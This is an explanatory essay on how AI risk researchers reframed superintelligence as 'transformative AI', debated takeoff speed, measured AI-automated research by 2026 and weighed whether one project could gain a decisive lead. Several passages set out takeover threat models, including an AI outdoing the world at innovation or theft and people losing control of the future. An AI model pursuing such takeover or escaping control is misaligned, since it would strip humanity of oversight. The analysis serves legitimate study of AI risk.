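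One way to recognize structural risk is to ask whether one person could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The harm was an accident if a more careful engineer would have prevented it, but its cause was structural if the danger would have been about the same whatever that engineer did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

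Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Because train schedules depended on one another, European governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one view, this helped turn a crisis into a huge war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI could contribute to a nuclear war in the same way, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

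They also discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The case is a good argument for looking at incentives, but it also shows that the categories overlap, since one engineer who resisted the pressure might have kept the brake on.

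FHI had studied a structural risk years before the term appeared. In the 2013 race model, every team does what is best for itself, and the danger comes from the competition between them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe extended this kind of reasoning to technologies far short of superintelligence.

### Superintelligence without a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler kept the word "superintelligence" but changed what it referred to. He observed that researchers had usually imagined superintelligence as a mind that chooses whatever actions best serve its goals. He thought they had borrowed this picture from idealized models of human decision-makers, and that the AI systems of the time were quite unlike minds.

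In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) presented his alternative in steps. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so developers can automate more and more of it. Automated research then improves the technology, including the tools for further research. The result is a growing set of services that can together do anything a general intelligence could, including create new services.

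In Drexler's model, a hospital that needed to interpret a new kind of scan could use several AI services instead of a single machine that can learn almost anything. One service would collect examples, another would train a system on them and a third would test it. The hospital would get a program that only reads scans. The services would be general because together they could produce such programs, none of which would need goals of its own.

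Progress could still be very rapid under this model, because the optimization power in Bostrom's relation could come from thousands of research tools as easily as from one machine improving itself. Drexler's argument therefore weakens the link between an intelligence explosion and an AI that takes control. One company or state could also still gain a decisive lead by owning the best services.

The blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed several conversations with Drexler, called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. One reason for doubt is that an owner might pay a great deal for an agent that could earn money with hardly any supervision, even if separate services would be safer. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a single language model that could attempt many tasks. This made it harder to distinguish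 a general system from a set of services.

### The best case for the broader view

Dafoe brought these ideas together in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, an essay from September 2020 written mainly for people concerned with the very long term. He described three perspectives on AI and thought each was useful:

- The superintelligence perspective concerns a machine far more capable than any human. He thought it most helpful for understanding a fast takeoff.
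- The ecology perspective concerns a world with many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. It includes Drexler's model and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace people from the economy without any single moment of takeover.
- The general-purpose technology perspective concerns how even ordinary AI could change work, surveillance, markets and war. Of the three, it is the closest to what most economists and policy analysts think.

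Dafoe's main argument was that a dangerous superintelligence would be sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. Nuclear war and permanent dictatorship, two of the dangers in his agenda, could result from much more ordinary AI. AI could also be a risk factor, making a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. He compared this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking may save more lives than investment in chemotherapy.

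Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent if the great powers cooperate and 20 percent if they are hostile. If the chance of hostility is 30 percent, the overall risk is 9.5 percent. If AI-driven changes in military power raise the chance of hostility to 50 percent, the overall risk rises to 12.5 percent, although nothing about superintelligence has changed. Someone who worried only about superintelligence would therefore still have reason to study ordinary military AI.

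The perspectives lead to different priorities. Dafoe thought that people who expect rapid self-improvement to give a machine a decisive advantage soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and help them with safety and good management. If the danger is spread over many scenarios, existing governments and institutions matter more, and so does expertise from outside AI. He wanted the field to become a "metropolis" closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated island.

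He still treated superintelligence as a serious concern. In the same essay he cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six from all causes combined.

Dafoe also doubted that researchers could solve the problem in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for international control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, quarrels over eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials, and nobody could have planned for these. Dafoe expected any detailed plan for controlling AI to fail too if it was written many years early. He estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of governance research came from things other than its findings, such as training experts who would be ready to advise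 when needed. This is a good reason to recruit widely, but it makes the field hard to evaluate, because a funder can't easily tell whether those experts will be useful.

A commenter on the essay challenged the claim that competition erodes safety. The commenter argued that customers often pay extra for safe products, and that Ford was giving people what they asked for, since only 2 percent of buyers wanted seatbelts when the company offered them as a $27 option. The commenter thought competition made AI dangerous mainly because a failure would harm outsiders. Dafoe replied that a contest can be wasteful even when only the contestants suffer. He gave the example of an all-pay auction, in which even the losers pay what they bid. If two people compete for a $100 prize this way, theory predicts that each will bid $50 on average, so together they will spend, on average, as much as the prize is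 worth.

### Why the researchers changed their terms

The participants mostly attributed the change to uncertainty. Dafoe wrote in his agenda that nobody knew which abilities would matter most, so researchers should consider many. Karnofsky had said something similar about the many possible routes to transformative AI. New arguments probably encouraged this view. Christiano, Hanson and Garfinkel doubted various parts of the case for explosive progress, and the 2018 desiderata paper thanks all three, and Drexler, for comments or discussion. But Karnofsky was already using the term "transformative AI" in 2016, so it can't have originated in Drexler's report.

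New recruits may also have contributed to the shift. Dafoe and Zwetsloot came from political science, which often explains wars by the situation states are in, and they explained risks from AI the same way. They called for more social scientists and historians to join the field. However, Dafoe also co-wrote the 2016 desiderata paper, so his arrival alone doesn't explain why the paper's wording changed. The shift may also have attracted such researchers, since a historian of technology has more to contribute to the study of transformative AI than to the design of a superintelligence.

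The evidence that FHI's researchers wanted policymakers to take them seriously is less direct. GovAI advised governments, and Dafoe noted that critics often attacked the superintelligence perspective for its strong assumptions. In his later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he acknowledged that some people find out-of-control AI implausible, and suggested starting instead from the familiar problem of controlling companies, armies and political parties. He was deliberately trying to persuade sceptics there, but this doesn't show that he chose the term "transformative AI" for the same reason. He also called AI a general-purpose technology in a presentation for the Future of Life Institute, whose supporters already worried about extreme risks (Dafoe 2019, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*).

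Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, two researchers outside Oxford, were more explicit. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they noted that many people think change on the scale of the industrial revolution is centuries away or impossible. They recommended a milder sense of "transformative AI" partly because it would be "more widely acceptable" to scholars.

Funding may also have influenced the change. Open Philanthropy coined the term "transformative AI" and gave FHI its largest grants, so researchers had a reason to adopt it. None of them gave this as a motive, and Dafoe set a lower threshold for the term than Open Philanthropy did, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had only wanted to please the funder. Uncertainty about AI is the best-documented explanation, although the other factors could all have made it easier for researchers to act on that uncertainty.

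### Vagueness and the missing question of speed

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the definition imagined something much too small, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death or the world wars.

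This confusion can mislead an audience even if nobody intends it. An official who agrees that AI will be transformative may be thinking of self-driving lorries, while the researcher who asked means the largest change since people began farming. The official then seems to support a claim they would have rejected if they had understood it.

The topics in a broad field may also have too little in common. Another commenter on Dafoe's essay couldn't see why a secret government project to build superintelligence and the effect of ordinary AI on inequality belonged under one heading. A defender of the heading replied that the expertise overlapped and that it was too early to know which problems were most urgent. The commenter accepted the second reason but doubted the first, arguing that studying nuclear weapons tells a researcher little about inequality. Dafoe had warned about a similar dilution.

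None of the definitions specifies how long the change should take, which is their most important omission. Two advisers could both see a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and still recommend very different policies. One who expects twenty years of gradual change might advise a government to revise its tax and employment laws as jobs disappear. The other, expecting little change until a three-week takeoff, would want emergency rules ready beforehand and close supervision of the leading laboratories.

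Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to define "transformative AI" more precisely. Their definition required "practically irreversible change", meaning change that even a motivated group with knowledge and resources couldn't undo. They distinguished three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is.

| Level | What changes | Comparison from history | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
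| Narrowly transformative | One area of life, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity | Much better language models |
| Radically transformative | Basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most paid work |

On this scale, Karnofsky's definition belongs at the top, while Dafoe's covers the top level and probably parts of the other two. The scale makes it easier to notice when people are talking about different things, but it is still somewhat vague, because people can disagree about which aspects of life are important and which changes are irreversible. For instance, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone excluded racial and gender bias in AI because they thought society could largely reverse it. But in her paper with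 Prunkl, Whittlestone had asked how unfair algorithms might irreversibly affect inequality.

The three levels don't include speed either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone asked whether the lower levels would come first and serve as a warning, or whether radical change could arrive without them. If it could, people would have to prepare for it very differently. This is much the same question as whether takeoff will be slow or fast, so the old disagreement was still unsettled under the new vocabulary.

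### The terms in 2025 and 2026

"Transformative AI" remained in use, but researchers didn't agree on a definition. Dafoe's handbook chapter, which gives both Karnofsky's definition and Dafoe's own, was still on the reading list of an AI governance course in autumn 2025. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry, last updated in 2023, uses Karnofsky's.

Some writers returned to the older terms. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, called for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence". Kreps wrote about an AGI race the same year, and Rost's 2026 work on political legitimacy is explicitly about superintelligence. These titles show that authors writing about policy no longer felt obliged to avoid the word "superintelligence", though they are too few to show which term is most common.

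Dafoe later moved on to another term, "frontier". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he described his job at Google DeepMind as director of frontier safety and governance. He called "frontier" almost a term of art for large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini. Regulators can identify such models as soon as a company builds them, whereas nobody can be sure that an AI system is transformative until it has changed the world.

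## Would progress be explosive?

Informed critics, several of them in regular contact with FHI, disputed from the start the claim that AI progress would become explosive. Most accepted that AI would eventually change the world and help improve itself, but they doubted that this would happen suddenly or begin in one small project. For years both sides argued mainly from analogies. By 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so researchers could begin to measure the feedback that Good and Bostrom had described.

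### One large innovation or many small ones

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public debate on the subject in 2008. Yudkowsky, who had written about self-improving AI since 2001, thought a single machine might go from obscurity to dominance within weeks or even hours. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of this scenario. In this scenario, a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI. The improved AI quickly finds more, until it is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined.

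Hanson objected that innovation rarely works like this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says most innovation consists of many small advances and occasional bigger ones. If an AI needs a hundred improvements of 0.7 percent each to become twice as good, a team that finds one of them first gains almost nothing over its rivals. Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away and saw nothing special in the AI boom of the time. Those two views now look much less plausible, but his argument about small steps doesn't depend on them.

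Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced at least one enormous jump. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* that people might not see such a jump coming. A dull person and a genius are close together on a scale that includes mice, though people think of them as far apart. An AI could therefore spend years below human level and then pass the whole human range quickly.

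Hanson thought Yudkowsky's case rested on the importance of a mind's architecture, and he hadn't seen architecture matter that much in practice.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff would be

Two of the best-known criticisms appeared within a day of each other in February 2018. One, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, measures a sudden jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the past rate. If a score normally rises by 2 points a year and a new system adds 20 at once, the jump is worth ten years. Large jumps are extremely rare in technology generally, and the group found no convincing argument that AI would be different, though it called the question open.

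The other was Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. In response to the comparison with chimpanzees, Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to build useful systems all along, so they are less likely to miss a large and easy improvement.

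Christiano defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | Roughly ordinary growth |
| 8 years | 9% | Close to China's average during its three fastest decades |
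| 4 years | 19% | Has to happen first in a slow takeoff |
| 1 year | 100% | Happens first in a fast takeoff |

By this definition, a takeoff would still be slow if, within about five years, the world went from ordinary growth to doubling its output in a single year. For governments that take several years to negotiate a treaty, this would differ little from a fast takeoff. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

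Yudkowsky doubted that world output would give much warning. He thought laws and habits could keep capable AI out of most of the economy until a system existed that could act without anyone's permission, so people could lose control of the future while the world economy was still growing 3 percent a year.

The test can also give odd results when output falls and then recovers. Kokotajlo applied it to estimates of past world output, looking for a doubling that was not preceded by one taking up to four times as long. Output declined between 1100 and 1300, then doubled in the next 300 years. This looks like a fast takeoff because output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years before 1200, so the later doubling wasn't a fast takeoff.

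### Doubts from inside FHI

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with a critic who worked at FHI itself. Garfinkel says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the interview was recorded about a year before its release, when his colleagues were already writing more about transformative AI than about superintelligence.

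Garfinkel questioned the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single system becomes able to outthink everyone while the rest of the world looks much as it does today. He thought it more likely that many systems would gradually take over more tasks. If developers automate AI research one task at a time, as Drexler expected, progress speeds up in stages, and people can learn from the failures of earlier, weaker systems.

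Gradual progress can still be very fast. World output over the last 10,000 years, for example, fits a curve that keeps getting steeper without a jump. The argument in *Superintelligence* doesn't require a single jump, and Bostrom's moderate takeoff could last for years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that AI safety researchers had mostly lost confidence in a sudden jump but kept their other basic assumptions.

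Tom Davidson, who later modelled takeoff for Open Philanthropy, predicted this sort of takeoff. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

### What the expert surveys can tell

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports one of the surveys behind the dates in FHI's policy papers. Vincent Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people, drawn from conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Of these, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90 percent chance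 by 2075.

Respondents then estimated the chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and within thirty. The median estimates were 10 percent and 75 percent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn cited the 75 percent figure, but it depends heavily on who replied. Among the most cited authors, the medians were only 5 percent and 50 percent. More than 40 percent of replies came from participants in the AGI conferences, who had presumably chosen the subject because they thought it promising.

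Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues chose a better sample for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). In 2016 they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about one in five, replied. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the researchers asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 122 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

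The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching that level. Experts in both surveys therefore took a fast takeoff seriously but thought it unlikely.

Grace's group repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The forecast date for a 50% chance of machines that could do every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Such a large change in one year makes the exact dates hard to rely on, although the direction of the change matches what has happened since.

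### The pace of progress in 2026

METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). The doubling time was about 89 days for the period since 2024, and more than six months for the whole period since 2019. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

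By May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so an acceleration during 2026 might not show up in its results. The tasks also differ from real work, where developers may reject code that passes an automatic test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single score, has a higher ceiling. Epoch reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its figures from September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once and then held steady, whereas an explosion would require it to keep speeding up.

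The share of research that AI does has risen much more sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development that it completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution.

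Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, perhaps because AI did too small a share of the work. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74 percent of the original time, making research about 35 percent faster. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way.

So far, events have followed Garfinkel's picture more closely than the brain in a box scenario. Developers have automated research in stages, with weaker systems in public use at each stage. Christiano's economic doublings haven't begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is consistent with a slow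 takeoff that hasn't started yet, but also with Yudkowsky's warning that the economy would react late.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming. Even full automation might not make progress explosive, since each new idea could be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

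They trace one round of the feedback. If researchers make AI algorithms 1 percent more efficient, a model of the same quality needs 1 percent less computing power to train. Judging from past data, this raises the best Epoch score by about 0.065 points. The better AI then makes research more productive, which improves efficiency further. If 1 percent more research effort brings 1 percent more efficiency, as rough historical figures imply, each round has to add at least 1 percent to research effort for the feedback to sustain itself. A one-point rise in the Epoch score would therefore have to add at least 1/0.065, or about 15 percent, to research effort.

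Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a gain of 1 percent leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent, so successive gains shrink. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be just over 4 percent per point.

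These figures can also account for the recent trend without an explosion. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together these are equivalent to having 12 to 15 times as much computing power each year. Each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points to the index, so it should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has.

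But it isn't certain that AI is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while a newer estimate they cite is a tenfold increase. With that figure in the same formula, a 1 percent gain would lead to a further gain of about 1.2 percent, enough for progress to keep accelerating. However, research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the result. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

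An average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If the first eight of those 16 points had made Anthropic's staff only 1.3 times as productive, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They cite estimates from three areas of AI research that 1 percent more research effort brings 1.2 to 1.9 percent more progress. If that relationship held and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

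Several things could get in the way:

| Possible obstacle | Why it might slow progress | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas become harder to find | Each advance needs more research | Estimates suggest automated research could overcome this, but the data are limited |
| Computing power | Researchers need computers to test ideas | Mixed; it depends on whether larger models require larger experiments |
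| Data | Text from the internet is running out | AI can learn from automatic tests in mathematics and coding, but less easily in biology |
| Tasks that AI can't do | People have to finish them | Theoretical models suggest fast automation could compensate |
| Slow processes | Training a model can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible, that AI hasn't reached the threshold for one, and that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the last two claims, so the two papers are not independent evidence for them. Several co-authors work for companies trying to automate AI research, which gives them good knowledge of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

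Forecasters were more doubtful when METR questioned them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 percent.

### How long an acceleration could last

Feedback that passes the threshold might produce only a short burst of rapid progress. AI is likely to help more with some parts of research than others, and the parts it helps least then limit overall progress. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might quickly become better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming,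 without improving much at messier work. In that case AI research could accelerate while most of the economy hardly changed.

They also cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, Hanson's doubts about architecture were well founded, but progress could still be explosive if AI could also produce better data.

The time each improvement takes sets another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the generation time. In Bostrom's relation with falling recalcitrance, a continuously improving machine could reach infinite intelligence after one year. If the same machine improves only once every three months, it reaches level 3.7 after one year, about 3,200 after two, and 2.6 million three months later. This is still faster than exponential growth, but the machine's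 intelligence remains finite at any given date, however large each improvement is.

For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. Ord describes an old model in which AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no step can take less than three months, speed increases 16-fold a year once that limit is reached. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, by default, to take the form of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For a government, even that would be close to the fast takeoff Bostrom described.

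### The measurement that would settle it

A rising benchmark score can't show whether AI is driving its own progress, because companies keep adding chips and staff. The most direct test would be to hold those inputs fixed and see whether algorithmic efficiency grows at an increasing rate. No company is likely to stop expanding for an experiment, so researchers have to estimate the strength of this feedback from its parts.

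The least certain part is how much a better model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on this, and say surveys of how productive people feel are a poor substitute. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. As a simple first step, a company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report much of this information.

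A randomized trial would be better still. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing power, and compare how much each group improved the next system. If one extra point on Epoch's index repeatedly made whole projects at least 15 percent more productive, and the other estimates held, the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. The trial would put the company at a disadvantage, since half of the teams would have to use the older model while rivals used their best.

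## Would a lead become decisive, and should anyone hold it?

An intelligence explosion would matter less for the balance of power if several companies and countries went through it at the same time. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to leave one project far enough ahead to take over the world, but many critics thought rivals, thieves or governments would close the gap. People who accept that a lead could become decisive also disagree about values. Some would like a responsible actor to hold that lead, while others want to make sure nobody does.

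### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, but still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

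Kokotajlo argued from military history. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He suggested that, on a similar scale for countries at war, the strongest country had on several occasions been 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. The comparison overstates the conqueror's advantage, because an army of 1939 would have needed fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 couldn't supply. But if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead would be enough with technology advancing 10 times as fast, and a lead of less than four months with it advancing 100 times as fast.

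No country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its early technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep its secrets better than a whole economy could, partly because it would have to keep them for only a few years. It could also use everyone else's published work while hiding its own. If other projects publish 100 ideas and the leader keeps 20 of its own secret, the leader can use 120 ideas and its rivals only 100, even though the leader found just a sixth of the total.

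He later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, which puts the rival three years behind. If everyone then finds ideas ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 a year and catches up in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's standard, a decisive lead would be thirty years before the speed-up and three years after it, which is 3,000 ideas in both cases. Faster progress therefore brings the leader no closer to world domination unless its stock of secrets also grows.

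Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates with its own engine, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind provides 90 percent of both cars' acceleration, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Published research is like the wind, while a company whose AI did most of its research in secret would be more like a car with a powerful engine. The correction therefore matters least in the case that worried Bostrom, an intelligence explosion inside one project. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasted several years could probably gain a decisive advantage, though he didn't derive that figure.

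One reader suggested that theft and leaks might not speed up as much as research, since they depend on people. A rival that relied entirely on a spy who copied the leader's work once a year would be at most one doubling behind if AI capability doubled every year, but twelve doublings behind just before each theft if it doubled every month. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would offset the shrinking of leads.

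### How long leads last

Epoch AI's capabilities index now provides some evidence of how long leads in AI last. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Another 17 models had taken the top place by June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

A company can lead for longer than any of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini was at the top for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days straight. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but in some of those changes one OpenAI model replaced another. Epoch also counts any increase in its estimated score, however small, which makes some leads look shorter than they were.

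Open-weight models give a better idea of how quickly a capability spreads, because anyone can download and run them. The table compares them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

| Comparison | How far open-weight models were behind | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 |
| Cyber tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute | 6 to 10 months | Models released January to September 2025 |
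| The same institute's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | Two models from 2026 |
| Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

For the general index, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer statistically significantly better. The stricter test requires the open model to have the higher estimated score. The average gap was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at the recent rate of 14 points a year, so six months is probably the more useful figure. The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems.

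The cyber results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In one of AISI's tests, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test is weak evidence of how either model would do against a well-protected company.

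These results don't include the largest recent advances. AISI found that the gains from two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the biggest jumps in cyber capability it had measured. It doesn't know how soon open models will match them. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

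Developers of closed models can restrict who uses these capabilities. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But the restrictions also give a few companies, and perhaps their governments, sole access to the strongest means of attack for those months. Open models can help people without access. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it.

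A seven-week lead is far below all of Kokotajlo's thresholds. A gap of four to seven months would exceed only the lowest threshold, which assumes progress 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At today's pace of progress, the evidence favours the critics who expected several projects to stay close together.

### What a three-month lead could be worth

A three-month lead could give a much larger advantage if AI began to improve faster. If capability doubles every T months, the leader has 2^(3/T) times the capability of its rival.

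| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.08 | 1.06 times |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 1 week | 13 | 8,192 times |

METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is close to the doubling time in the third row. At that rate, a developer whose model can do eight-hour tasks when its rival's can manage only four-hour ones has a commercial advantage, but it can't conquer anyone. With a doubling time of one week, the leader's systems might have designed weapons and defences that the rival couldn't understand. A benchmark gap measured before an acceleration therefore gives a rough idea of the head start, but not of how large the advantage would become.

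The table's figures depend on the rival staying three months behind. If the leader published its methods or a spy copied its model, the advantage could disappear in a day. It would also be temporary if growth reached a limit. If capability doubled every month but stopped after ten doublings, the leader would reach the limit after ten months and its rival after thirteen, and from then on they would be equal. The leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted, which is a reason to worry about how even a cautious leader would behave.

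### Governments, coalitions and nuclear weapons

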